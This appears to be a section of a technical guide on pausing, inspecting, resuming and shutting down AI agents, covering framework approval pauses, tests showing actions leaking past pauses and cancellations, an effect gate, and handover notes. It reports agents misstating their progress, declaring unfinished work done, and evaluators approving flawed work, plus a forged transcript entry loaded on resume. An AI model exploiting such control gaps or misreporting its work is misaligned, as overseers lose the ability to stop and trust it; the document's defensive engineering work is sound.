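Agent frameworks are libraries from which developers build harnesses, and many of them can pause a run until a person approves an action. In LangGraph, a widely used framework, a developer calls `interrupt()` in the workflow. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that LangGraph then saves its state and waits indefinitely. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar feature of the OpenAI Agents SDK that lets a program save a run with pending approvals and resume it later. Under AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, a run ends when it needs an answer, and AG-UI's *Interrupts* specifies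 that a new run carries the person's response. No process has to stay alive in the meantime, so even an overnight wait uses few resources.

An approval pause takes effect only where the developer has placed one, so a supervisor can't use it to halt an agent at an arbitrary moment. It also may not hold back all of the agent's work.

### Testing whether a stop is a stop

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what agent frameworks do when someone pauses, rejects, cancels or times out a run. Khan, an independent researcher, set four conditions for a real stop:

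- **Approval:** no effect that the pause is meant to control happens before the person decides.
- **Rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- **Resumption:** each intended effect happens at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has learned that the run stopped, no further effect of that run happens.

An effect happens when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. Work the tool does before then does not count as an effect.

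Khan infers these conditions from the features' names, their documentation and advice to practitioners. No framework formally promises them. According to LangGraph's documentation, interrupts "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, and according to OpenAI's guide, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

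The basic tests use no language model. Each is a tiny workflow of ordinary functions that add an entry to a log when a real tool would have its effect. Khan defined each violation in advance, so every test gives a yes or no answer. He repeated the tests in at least three environments and got the same results. The tests show what a framework allows, but not how often it happens in practice.

The six frameworks cover four ways of running steps in parallel. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

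| Framework and version | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
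| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | Lands late, before the caller gets the timeout error |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with an approval pause failed the first test. The pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead. That action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the person's decision, so even an immediate rejection of the plan could not have prevented it.

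Khan tested which effects still happen during a pause by running 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which executes parallel branches in rounds. All 577 effects scheduled in the same round as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on its own path. The pause therefore holds back later rounds and the steps that follow the approval, but it doesn't stop the rest of the current round.

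It therefore matters where the developer puts the approval. If the upgrade's approval step and the order for a test machine are on separate branches, the order goes out while the person is still reading the request. Putting the approval inside the ordering tool, ahead of the order itself, makes the order wait. OpenRouter, whose agent library Khan did not test, documents that calls needing no approval run immediately while the others wait. In Strands Agents, another framework outside the study, a developer can hold an entire batch of tool calls before any of them runs. This prevents calls from running while another in the batch awaits approval, but it delays harmless calls too.

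### Repeated and late effects

The repeated effects occur because LangGraph resumes by restarting the interrupted node, which is a single step of the workflow. LangChain documents that any code before the interrupt runs again, so code that places an order there places it twice. In Khan's tests, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated effects, while LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK kept the results of completed work. Developers can avoid the repetition by putting the effect after the interrupt or in a separate node. Khan also reported a related fault to LangGraph's developers. If the program crashes while saving a checkpoint, a completed step may run again on one machine but not on another.

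Whether a tool stops when cancelled often depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function, which gives up control while it waits, and such tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. A tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program, kept running and took effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools kept running. An operator who clicks "cancel" usually can't tell which kind of tool is running.

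The frameworks differed most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the effect happened after the program had reported the timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the late effect had happened. OpenAI's SDK does not let developers set its time limit on a tool that it cannot cancel. This seems the most transparent design, because developers learn about the problem while writing the program.

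Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform that records completed steps so that a restarted workflow can reuse their results. Temporal did not repeat effects on resumption, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and tools that did not check in regularly finished their work after cancellation. Khan does not count these as failures to work as documented, because Temporal's documentation does not suggest that the platform prevents them. A team that moves its agent to such a platform still needs another way to hold back parallel effects.

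### How often models trigger the problem

Khan next measured how often models propose a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, a combination that can trigger a leak. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the highest overall rate, proposing both in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the consequential tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent, and DeepSeek's V4-flash never did.

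Khan ran an end-to-end test that connected live models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to cause a leak. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an effect happened during the approval pause. Each model had 300 runs, and this happened in 133 of them with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The effect leaked whenever a model proposed the parallel plan.

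That last result follows largely from the set-up. Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The other tools in the tasks were all read-only, so attaching the approval to the consequential tool itself would have let only lookups run during the pause. The 215 leaks show that the failure can occur with real models and an unmodified framework, but not how often it occurs in deployed agents.

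The gap stayed latent on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark built by other researchers. Across 431 turns with tool calls, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also included a lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes into one batch in 9 of 52 cases, and Claude never did.

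The pattern changes when a task calls for two independent actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, including deploying a release and notifying the team, and it issued both actions at once in all 500 runs. Ordering a test machine and telling the team about it would also be two independent actions. Khan searched public bug trackers too and found 13 direct reports of related failures, but none in which a parallel action ran while someone was deciding. The models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may issue actions together more or less often. Since the frameworks do not enforce the order, a team should not rely on the model to issue actions one at a time.

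### An effect gate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options while an approval is pending. It can make all effects in the step wait, let some of them happen, or check each effect at a point outside the step's own schedule. Khan built SoundGate, a separate program, to do the third.

Before a tool causes an effect, it sends SoundGate the run's identity, a key that names the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. The gate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same effect, or if a person has rejected the effect. Otherwise, it releases the effect unless approval is needed, in which case it holds the effect. The tool acts only after a release. If a forgotten thread in the upgrade tries to order a test machine after the supervisor has cancelled the run at the gate, the gate refuses the order. In the 1,200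 live runs, no effect leaked when all effects went through the gate.

The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the gate. The connecting code is 22 lines of Python, but a team has to find every tool that can change something, and any tool it misses bypasses the gate. Khan therefore tested network rules that let tools reach only the gate. With these rules, a forgotten tool fails with a visible error instead of acting unchecked. Writing to a shared folder does not use the network, so it needs separate restrictions.

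The key must also stay the same when a step repeats, so the model should not invent it, for the reason given in *ACRFence*. The harness can build it from the task instead, for example "test machine for the library upgrade", provided that the task needs only one machine.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per write and a maximum of 3.3. Each episode took over half a minute. If the gate's decisions must survive a crash, it saves each one to disk before responding, which raises the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds on Khan's workstation. When the gate is down, tools must refuse to act, so an outage halts all effects until someone restores the gate.

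An approval request made at 2:40 a.m. could wait hours for an answer, so Khan uses a small program to reject any request still undecided after a set time. While a request waits, the agent can still read files and call the model. The approval gate cannot recall an order it has already released. It has no command to pause a whole run, but a supervisor could get a similar result by marking every effect as needing approval.

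### Choosing a pause

A supervisor can combine these methods for a routine pause. It first asks the harness to halt at a safe point, and an effect gate can hold back new effects while it waits. If the harness does not reach a safe point in time, the supervisor can freeze the container.

| Purpose | Suitable pause | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop local activity at once to inspect it | Control-group freezer or container pause | Model requests already sent, remote tools, outside orders |
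| Free the hardware during a long wait | Snapshot of the whole machine | Outside orders, while open connections break |
| Prepare for a planned reboot | Halt at a safe point | The current step until it ends, and background jobs |
| Cut off a model reply and keep the agent idle | Interrupt combined with a pause request | Tool calls that cannot be interrupted |
| Let a person decide on one action | Approval attached to the tool that performs it | Parallel branches |
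| Hold back every effect that needs approval | Effect gate on all tools | Reading, computing and effects already released |

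## Confirming a freeze, inspecting the agent and letting it continue

The first reply to a pause request shows only that the request arrived, not that the agent has stopped. When a client interrupts Codex, OpenAI's protocol first returns an empty confirmation, and the turn ends some time later. In Anthropic's hosted agents, the call returns as soon as the interrupt is queued, and the `processed_at` field stays empty until the agent applies the interrupt. The supervisor therefore needs a second reply once the agent has stopped, and a way to check that reply.

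### The freeze handshake

No standard defines this exchange for agents. The sequence below combines steps that separate products and papers document.

1. The supervisor writes a pause request to permanent storage, with an identifier, the agent's epoch number and a time limit.
2. The harness reads the request at its next check and starts no new model calls or tool calls.
3. Open tool calls finish, or the harness marks them as open in the session log.
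4. The harness saves its state and replies with a state report that carries the request's identifier.
5. The supervisor compares the report with its own observations and, if they agree, records the pause as confirmed.
6. If the report is late or wrong, the supervisor uses a harder pause, such as freezing the container.

In the overnight upgrade, the order for the test machine may still be unconfirmed when the test suite ends at 2:43. The harness can't make the outside company answer, so it marks the order as open and includes it in the report.

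The harness should save the agent's state before it confirms a pause. The framework for scientific agents in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and the workspace before announcing the pause. If a harness announced the pause first and crashed before saving, the supervisor would have received confirmation but might not be able to resume the run.

A supervisor has to handle work outside the current turn separately, because an interrupt may not stop it. According to the change notes in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, an interrupt leaves background terminals running, and a client has to send another request to stop them. In Anthropic's hosted agents, an interrupt does not end open workflow runs. Those runs can keep the session busy, so a supervisor that waits only for the event marking the session as idle may wait forever.

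### Why the request must survive a crash

Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, the documentation of an agent framework, shows what goes wrong without permanent storage. In version 6, an interrupt looked up the running agent in an in-memory table in the process that received the request. If the agent was running in another process, the request failed with the error `INTERRUPT_NOT_LOCAL`. Version 7 writes the request to a shared store, where the process running the agent finds it at its next checkpoint.

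The same change protects against crashes. Suppose an operator requests a pause at 2:40, the harness crashes at 2:41, and the supervisor restarts it ten seconds later. Because the request is in the store, the new harness can read it before taking its first step. If the request had existed only in memory, the new harness would carry on with the upgrade while the operator believed it had stopped. *hive-c0re*, a program that runs agents in containers, keeps its list of pending stops in memory, so restarting it erases the list.

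A stored request can also take effect after the caller has stopped waiting. Helix Agents waits about ten seconds by default for the agent to acknowledge an interrupt and then returns a timeout error, but the request stays valid. Some runtimes look for the request only at checkpoints. If the next checkpoint is at 2:43, an interrupt sent at 2:40 would time out at 2:40:10 and take effect at 2:43. If the pause is no longer needed, the supervisor has to withdraw the request before then, or the agent will pause unexpectedly.

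For a routine pause, the time limit in step 6 should exceed the longest normal tool call, so here it should be more than eight minutes. If the supervisor does freeze the container, it should leave the request in the store so that, after the thaw, the harness can find it, halt at the next safe point and send the missing report.

### The state report

The report should contain at least five fields, each of which the supervisor can check without the harness.

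| Field | What the supervisor learns | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Last log entry | Where the run stopped | Read the session log and look for later entries |
| Open calls | Which effects may still happen | Search the log for calls without a result, then ask the outside service |
| Child processes | What still runs on the machine | List the processes in the agent's control group or container |
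| Epoch number | Whether the current copy of the agent replied | Compare it with the supervisor's own stored number |
| Spending so far | How much of the budget is left | Compare it with the model provider's records and outside bills |

The harness fills in these fields from its own memory, so if a fault made it lose track of a child process, that process will be missing from the report. The framework in *Research-Native by Construction* avoids a similar problem with interrupted subtasks by searching for runs that started and never ended, because a crash may have cut short any index of them.

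Anthropic's hosted agents supply the spending field automatically. Just before a session goes idle, it emits its running totals of tokens, active time and cost at list prices. These totals would not include the rented test machine, so the supervisor has to add that bill. When a provider doesn't report a figure, the framework in *Research-Native by Construction* records it as unknown, never as zero, so that a gap in the records doesn't look like a saving.

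A status word by itself is weak evidence of what an agent is doing. In Helix Agents, a process that has died can still have the status "running", so the framework allows a resume from that status. *Research-Native by Construction* distinguishes between working, parked, waiting for a person and idle, and uses "unknown" when there is too little evidence to tell. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* recommends a separate "waiting" state that includes, where possible, the event or deadline that will end the wait.

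The outside checks should not all use the same connection. Anthropic reports that in an early version of its hosted agents, engineers could see a stuck session only through its event stream, where a bug in the harness, a lost packet and an offline container all looked the same.

Ordinary code should produce the report, because a model can be wrong about its own progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models end each message to a simulated customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, and checked the tags by replaying the conversation in a fresh test environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct tag in 91 to 99 percent of cases before they had changed anything, 6 to 12 percent between their first change and completion, and 87 to 89 percent after the task was complete. Most of the wrong tags in the middle period named a stage that the task had already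 left.

The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers had removed a wrapper around its replies. After the task was complete, it was right in only 48 percent of cases. The tests covered customer service, so a coding agent may do better or worse. A supervisor that asked such a model whether the upgrade was finished might restart work that was already done.

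### Reading log and files from the same moment

A supervisor that reads the log and the files while the agent is still working can infer a state that the run was never in. Suppose nobody pauses the upgrade at 2:40 and it continues as follows.

| Time | Latest test result in the log | Version of the edited file |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | None, tests still running | Old |
| 2:43 | Failed | Old |
| 2:44 | Failed, second test run begins | New |
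| 2:52 | Passed | New |

If the supervisor copies the files at 2:40 and reads the log at 2:52, it pairs a passing test result with the old file, which failed the test. If it does these in the reverse order, it finds an edit that isn't in the log, which looks like tampering. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of restoring an agent to such a mismatched state. If the conversation contains "tests passed" but the workspace dates from before the patch, the agent may submit the vulnerable file without testing it again.

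*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) explains when separately recorded parts of a system combine into a state the system could have been in. In its example, two processes pass a single token back and forth over channels. An observer records the first process while it holds the token. The process then sends the token, and the observer records the channel with the token in it. The combined record contains two tokens instead of one. If the observer instead records the channel while it is empty, and then records the process after it has sent the token, the record contains none.

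Let n be the number of messages the process has sent when the observer records the process, and n′ the number it has sent when the observer records the channel. A consistent record requires n = n′. In the record with two tokens, n is 0 and n′ is 1. In the record with no tokens, n is 1 and n′ is 0.

Their algorithm meets this condition without stopping the system. One process records its own state, then sends a special message called a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. Every other process does the same when it receives its first marker. A message counts as in transit if it arrives after the receiver has recorded its state but before the marker on the same channel. The algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message in order.

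The resulting snapshot may also show a state that never occurred. But the system could have reached that state from its state when recording began, and could have gone on from there to its state when recording ended. No run of the upgrade could pass through a state that combines "tests passed" with the old file.

An agent's log and files are easier to read after a freeze, because they have stopped changing. All the agent's parts must be frozen before the reading begins. crosvm's *Architecture*, which documents a program that runs virtual machines, warns of losing data when the virtual machine stops while its helper processes on the host keep running. To save pending interrupts (signals from devices), crosvm stops the devices, moves every pending interrupt into one component and then saves that component. Letting open tool calls finish before a freeze works in much the same way.

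The company that rents out the test machine won't freeze or send markers, so the supervisor should treat the unconfirmed order as a message in transit. It should ask the company about the order separately and record when the answer arrives.

### What to inspect, and in what order

It is sensible to inspect first whatever can still change during the pause. In the upgrade, this includes the outside order, because the machine may already be incurring charges. Remote tools and model requests sent before the pause can also still change. The processes and their memory come next, because a reboot would erase them. The test suite, for example, may hold output that the harness has not yet read.

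The supervisor can inspect the session log and the workspace third, because neither will be lost in the meantime. It reads the log backward from the last entry and compares the logged edits with the actual changes to the files. If a file changed without a matching entry, a background process may have written to it.

After that, the supervisor should read the conversation that the model will receive next. It can differ from the log because the harness may have shortened it. It may also contain forged messages. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a forged record in a saved transcript was loaded as a user message when the agent resumed. Finally, the supervisor should check the agent's permissions, scheduled tasks and remaining budget, which matter once it runs again.

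Inspecting a paused agent should not change its state, because the supervisor may decide to continue from exactly that point. Codex provides the `thread/read` request for this purpose. It returns a stored conversation without loading it into memory, whereas `thread/resume` reopens the conversation for further work. A new message ends the pause in both Anthropic's hosted agents and the Electric proposal, so asking the agent what it was doing could trigger a tool call.

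If a question is worth asking the agent, the supervisor can copy the conversation with `thread/fork` and ask the copy, in a read-only sandbox. Tests and build tools write files, so they should run on a copy of the workspace. Comparing hashes (short values computed from file contents) from before and after the inspection will show whether any of the original files changed.

The log is the safest thing to read because it is stored outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's early design, an engineer who wanted more than the event stream had to open a shell inside the container. The container often held user data, so in practice engineers could not debug it.

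### Four decisions after the inspection

The supervisor, or the person running it, can now let the agent continue, let it continue with a correction, return it to an earlier state, or stop it. In Helix Agents, the first three are modes of the resume command, and the fourth is a separate operation, abort, which marks the run as permanently failed.

**Continue** is the right command if the agent was doing the right thing and nothing it depends on has changed. Only one process should be able to give it. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that if several processes resume the same paused run, each can trigger the approved effect. Helix Agents changes the status from "interrupted" to "active" in one indivisible step, so a second caller gets an error.

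**Continue with a correction** adds a message to the conversation. For the upgrade, the correction might be that the pause lasted from 2:43 to 7:10, that the outside company has confirmed one test machine, and that the agent must not order another. Anthropic's recent models also accept system messages mid-session. These give the correction more authority than a user message would, and they apply to all later turns. Agents often keep working from outdated assumptions after such a change, so it makes sense to pause again after the next step and check.

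**Returning to an earlier state** suits a run that went wrong at an identifiable point. Codex's `thread/rollback` removes recent turns from the conversation, but the files must be restored separately. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, lets the model act only after checking that the restored environment matches recorded tool outputs, stored values and hashes.

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo effects outside the agent. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval, authorizes payment to one supplier, and then returns to the checkpoint to compare another. If it relies only on the restored workspace, it could ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well. The supervisor therefore has to base its decision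 on a record that the rollback does not change.

The supervisor **stops** the agent when the work is no longer wanted or the inspection found something the supervisor cannot explain. It can keep the agent frozen while saving the evidence.

### Hazards of thawing

A frozen program continues with its next instruction as soon as the supervisor thaws it. The supervisor should therefore make every check it can from outside before thawing the program. After that, it should keep the pause request in place and the effect gate closed until it has finished the remaining checks.

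The supervisor checks the lease first. If the epoch number has risen during the pause, another agent has the task, and the old one must not continue. Otherwise, the supervisor checks that its own renewals have kept the lease valid, because the agent's clock may be wrong.

When a virtual machine resumes from saved memory, its clock can still show the time at which it stopped. Klocker (2026), in *sync guest time on resume and snapshot of saved state*, proposed an option to correct this in Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. In *Outdated System Time after Suspension*, a discussion on the hosting company Fly.io's forum, a resumed machine showed 3:45:46 when the time was 3:50:52. Suppose an agent on such a machine renewed a 60-second lease at 2:43:00 and was paused 20 seconds later. If it resumed at 2:48:26, its clock would still show 2:43:20, and it would calculate that 40 seconds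 remained on a lease that had expired more than four minutes earlier.

A slow clock can also break logins. In *Auto-suspend results in JWT error*, another discussion on that forum, a program failed to log users in after a suspension. Login tokens can carry a time before which they are not valid, so a machine whose clock is five minutes behind may reject a new token. Before taking a step, the harness should compare the machine's clock with the host's. Correcting the clock can set off old timers, so the harness should reset them too.

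AWS's *Working with snapshots* notes that a snapshot preserves connections along with memory and disk, so connections that broke during the pause can still look open. The harness should close every old connection, open a new one and test it with a harmless read. The outcome of any request still in progress on an old connection is unknown, so the harness must not record the request as failed.

Credentials may have expired or been revoked. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may authorize a transaction, points out that a credential with a valid signature and a future expiry date may still have been revoked. Checking for this requires asking the issuer for the credential's current status at the moment of use. Anthropic's hosted agents reduce the problem by keeping the credentials for many tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them for each call, so the frozen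 memory contains no old copy of them.

The supervisor should also check permissions before the agent resumes. *Ring-0 by Default* found that a resumed coding agent did not inherit its earlier permission mode, although its scheduled tasks persisted. The supervisor should therefore set the mode explicitly and review the schedule before the thaw. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, rechecks permissions when it starts a copy from a checkpoint and removes any that have expired or been revoked. The framework in *Research-Native by Construction* rebuilds its rules and list of tools each time the agent resumes, so that the agent works under the current rules.

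An approval can become invalid even if its text doesn't change. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an approved refund of $73 under a limit of $80, with a notice to an internal help desk.

| Change since the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The dashboard gets a new colour theme | The earlier analysis still applies, but the system checks the budget and permissions again |
| The refund becomes $50 | The system analyses the effect again, and the approval may still cover it |
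| The notice would go to an outside address | The system refuses it |
| The limit falls to $40 | The refund is no longer allowed, although the action is the same |
| The confirmation of the refund gets lost | The system looks up whether the refund happened and does not pay again on the old approval |

For this check, the supervisor has to store the conditions along with the approval. The conditions for the test machine might be the supplier, the maximum price, the branch under test and an expiry time. If a colleague merged another version of the library at 6 a.m., the machine may no longer be needed, and the person who approved it should decide again.

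The comparison has to happen immediately before the effect. Zheng and colleagues show that a change of plan that was safe when the system checked it can become unsafe after another call, even one that needed no new authorization. Their runtime then discards the earlier result and checks again. In the upgrade, the effect gate is the natural place for the comparison, since the order has to pass through it anyway.

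## Asking an agent to shut down and hand over its work

A supervisor can first ask an agent to shut down, and force it to stop only if it misses the time limit. The supervisor may need to stop the agent because a reboot is planned, the agent is moving to another server, or a team no longer needs the work.

### The sequence

No standard covers this procedure for agents. The order below combines steps from several products' documentation with the leases and open calls described earlier.

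| Step | In the overnight upgrade | Does it need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new work | The harness accepts no more messages and starts no more tool calls | No |
| 2. Reach a safe point | It waits for open steps to end or cuts them short | No, but it may have to wait for a reply |
| 3. Settle or mark open calls | It cancels the test suite and logs the order for the test machine as unconfirmed | No |
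| 4. Save state | It writes the conversation and the file changes to permanent storage | No |
| 5. Write a handover note | The note covers the open order, the next step and the approaches that failed | Yes, for the reasons behind the work |
| 6. Release claims | The harness gives up its lease on the upgrade | No |
| 7. Exit with a status | It records that the stop was orderly, then ends | No |

A harness needs very little code for a basic shutdown and handover. *Long-Lived Agent with Checkpoint/Resume*, a published example of a research agent from Agents4Science, uses a short function that runs when the operating system signals the program to exit. The function saves a checkpoint and ends the process with exit code 0, without calling the model. In the sample run, the agent is interrupted during the second of four tasks and starts with that task when it resumes. If the task had already placed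 an order, the agent could place it twice, and Agents4Science advises production systems to make tasks safe to run again. The function also runs as soon as the signal arrives, so it may save a half-updated state. It would be safer for the function to set a flag and for the main loop to save the checkpoint and exit at the next safe point.

Step 3 requires a separate decision for each open call. The harness can cancel the test suite, because a successor can rerun it in eight minutes. Closing the connection to the company that rents out test machines would not cancel the order. If the company offers a way to look up orders, the harness can check once. Otherwise it marks the order as unconfirmed and leaves it for the successor to settle.

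The harness should release its lease only after its last write. If it releases the lease earlier, the supervisor may start a successor that could edit the same files or read an unfinished note. If the harness dies before releasing the lease, the successor only has to wait for the lease to expire.

An exit code of 0 doesn't give the supervisor enough information for the last step. Symphony starts another session after a clean exit if the task is still open, so it could immediately restart an agent that an operator had just shut down. Scion would leave the agent stopped, but the next start would not continue the old conversation. Before sending the request, the supervisor should record why it is stopping the agent, and the harness should record which steps it completed.

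team_core's *supervisor.rs*, the source code of a small supervisor for agents, reports how each stop went. It sends the agent the equivalent of Ctrl-C and checks every quarter of a second whether the agent's terminal session has ended. If the session ends in time, the result is "Graceful". Otherwise the supervisor kills it and returns "TimedOutKilled", which a comment in the code describes as a sign that the time limit needs adjusting. The check covers only the terminal session, however. A harness that crashed on receiving Ctrl-C would also count as graceful, so a supervisor should look for a completed save as well.

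### Fitting the sequence into 30 seconds

Many agents run on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of servers, starting and stopping them in units called pods. By default, a pod has 30 seconds to shut down, according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains that any containers still running after that receive SIGKILL, a signal that ends a process immediately.

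Suppose a shutdown request arrives during the upgrade at 2:35, just after the test suite has started in the background. The tests need another eight minutes, and the model needs 25 more seconds to finish its current reply. Writing a handover note would take the model 15 seconds, and saving the state would take five. The reply would finish while the tests are running, so it adds no time to the first row below.

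| What the harness does | Time needed | Fits into 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the tests, gets the note, saves | 480 + 15 + 5 = 500 s | No |
| Cancels the tests, waits for the reply, gets the note, saves | 25 + 15 + 5 = 45 s | No |
| Cancels the tests, waits for the reply, saves without a note | 25 + 5 = 30 s | Only with no delay anywhere |
| Cancels the tests and the reply, gets the note, saves | 15 + 5 = 20 s | Yes, with 10 s to spare |
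| Cancels the tests and the reply, saves without a note | 5 s | Yes, with 25 s to spare |

The harness should drop the tests first, since they take by far the longest and a successor can repeat them exactly. It should drop the unfinished reply next, because the reply has not caused any effects yet and the model can write another from the saved conversation, although it may choose a different next step. The harness should drop the note third, but it should always save the state.

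It also makes sense to save the state before asking for the note. The state is then safe after five seconds, and only the note can be lost if the model provider replies slowly. The harness could stop waiting for the note at 25 seconds, which leaves five seconds to store whatever has arrived, release the lease and exit.

Other tasks can use up part of the 30 seconds. Kubernetes lets a team define a preStop hook, a command that runs as part of the shutdown, and Google Cloud points out that the countdown continues while the hook runs. If a hook spends ten seconds copying log files, the 20-second plan has no margin left and the agent should skip the note.

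A team can raise the limit with the setting `terminationGracePeriodSeconds`. Google Cloud's example of 60 seconds would be enough for the 45-second plan, but waiting for the tests would require about ten minutes. Kubernetes moves on as soon as the program exits, so a long limit doesn't slow down a healthy agent. But a hung harness would delay a reboot by the full ten minutes. The limit could depend on the reason for the stop: several minutes for a planned move, 30 seconds for an urgent reboot, and no wait if the agent appears to be doing damage.

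The supervisor can also get the note after the agent has exited. Since the harness has saved the conversation, another process can send a copy to the same model, with all tools switched off, and ask for a summary. This doesn't use any of the 30 seconds, but the model has to read the conversation again. For 300,000 tokens, that would cost between six cents and $2.40 at the Fable 5.2 prices given earlier.

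### Handover notes for a successor with no memory

An agent that continues the saved conversation may hardly need a handover note, but one that starts with an empty conversation has only the information in its instructions, the files and the note. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, compares the second case to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

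Anthropic's engineers saw two kinds of failure when Claude built web applications over many sessions. In the first, an agent would attempt too much at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. The next agent found half-written, undocumented code and spent a long time guessing what had happened and getting the application to work again. The second kind came later in a project, when a new agent would see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished.

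To prevent this, the first session gets a special prompt and writes no features. It creates a script that starts the application, a progress file where agents log what they have done, and a first Git commit (a saved version of the project). It also expands the user's short request into a detailed list of requirements. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and all were initially marked as failing. An agent can therefore check what remains before it declares the project finished.

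According to a talk summary by AI Engineer, a conference series, Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON because its models overwrote JSON less often than Markdown, a format for ordinary text. Models can still overwrite JSON, so if the list must stay intact, the harness could reject any change except to the field that records whether a feature passes.

The agent begins every later session by reading the progress file. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, it is also instructed to work on one feature at a time, commit the result with a descriptive message, update the progress file, and use Git to undo bad changes. It should leave the code in a state that the team could merge.

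An agent with 30 seconds left cannot get half-converted code to pass its tests. Without calling the model, the harness can commit the changes to a separate branch and label them as unfinished. The successor can then choose whether to continue from them or from the last version that passed its tests.

Working in small units also shortens the shutdown. If the agent doing the upgrade commits each file it converts and then updates the progress file, its handover note has to cover only the minutes since the last entry, and a crash loses no more than that. A team that relies on a long note written at shutdown will have no note if the machine crashes first.

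The note works best in two parts. The harness can use the session log to list the last commit that passed, the files still to convert, the canceled test run and the unconfirmed order for a test machine. The model adds what the log doesn't show clearly, for example that it tried a compatibility layer and gave it up because two other libraries broke, or that one test was already failing before the upgrade. If the note left out the failed compatibility layer, a successor might spend an hour trying it again.

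The model should not decide alone what counts as done. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see it is mediocre. A separate evaluating agent helped, but early versions found real problems and then talked themselves into approving the work. The evaluator's judgments seemed reasonable only after several rounds of adjustment. For the upgrade, the harness can mark a file as converted only when a test run has passed on that exact version.

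The note also should not be the only record, because it is hard to know in advance which details a summary must keep for later steps. In Anthropic's hosted agents, a new harness can request any part of the session log, such as the events just before a particular action, so a successor that finds a gap in the note can look up what happened.

### Work that arrives during the shutdown

Refusing new work is difficult because a message can arrive just as the supervisor decides that the agent is idle. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* covers this problem for agents whose conversation runs on OpenAI's servers but whose commands run on a machine the customer supplies. The customer may switch off that machine between tasks to save money.

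Suppose the upgrade has finished and the machine is off. At 7:00:00 a colleague asks the agent to add a line to the release notes, so OpenAI's service requests a machine and the customer's program starts it. At 7:00:20 the machine connects, which fulfils the request. The service can now send an event that marks the session as idle, because the turn for the colleague's message has not started yet. A program that switches off machines whenever it receives this event would switch off the one it had just started, leaving the agent no machine on which to handle the message.

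OpenAI therefore advises against shutting down on an idle event alone. The program should cancel a pending shutdown when the service requests a connection or starts executing something, and check the state again right before it stops the machine. A message could still arrive between that check and the stop, the same gap that Kleppmann described for leases. One component should therefore handle both startup and shutdown, so that the two never overlap. If an application can't coordinate them, OpenAI recommends leaving the machine on.

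This advice applies to a shutdown whose only purpose is to save money, which new work should override. If an operator has ordered the agent to stop, it should stop even when new work arrives. OpenAI's clean-up instructions are to stop accepting new input first, then deal with any startup already in progress, which could otherwise leave a machine running after everyone believes it is off. Deleting the conversation does not switch off the machine, so the program has to do both.

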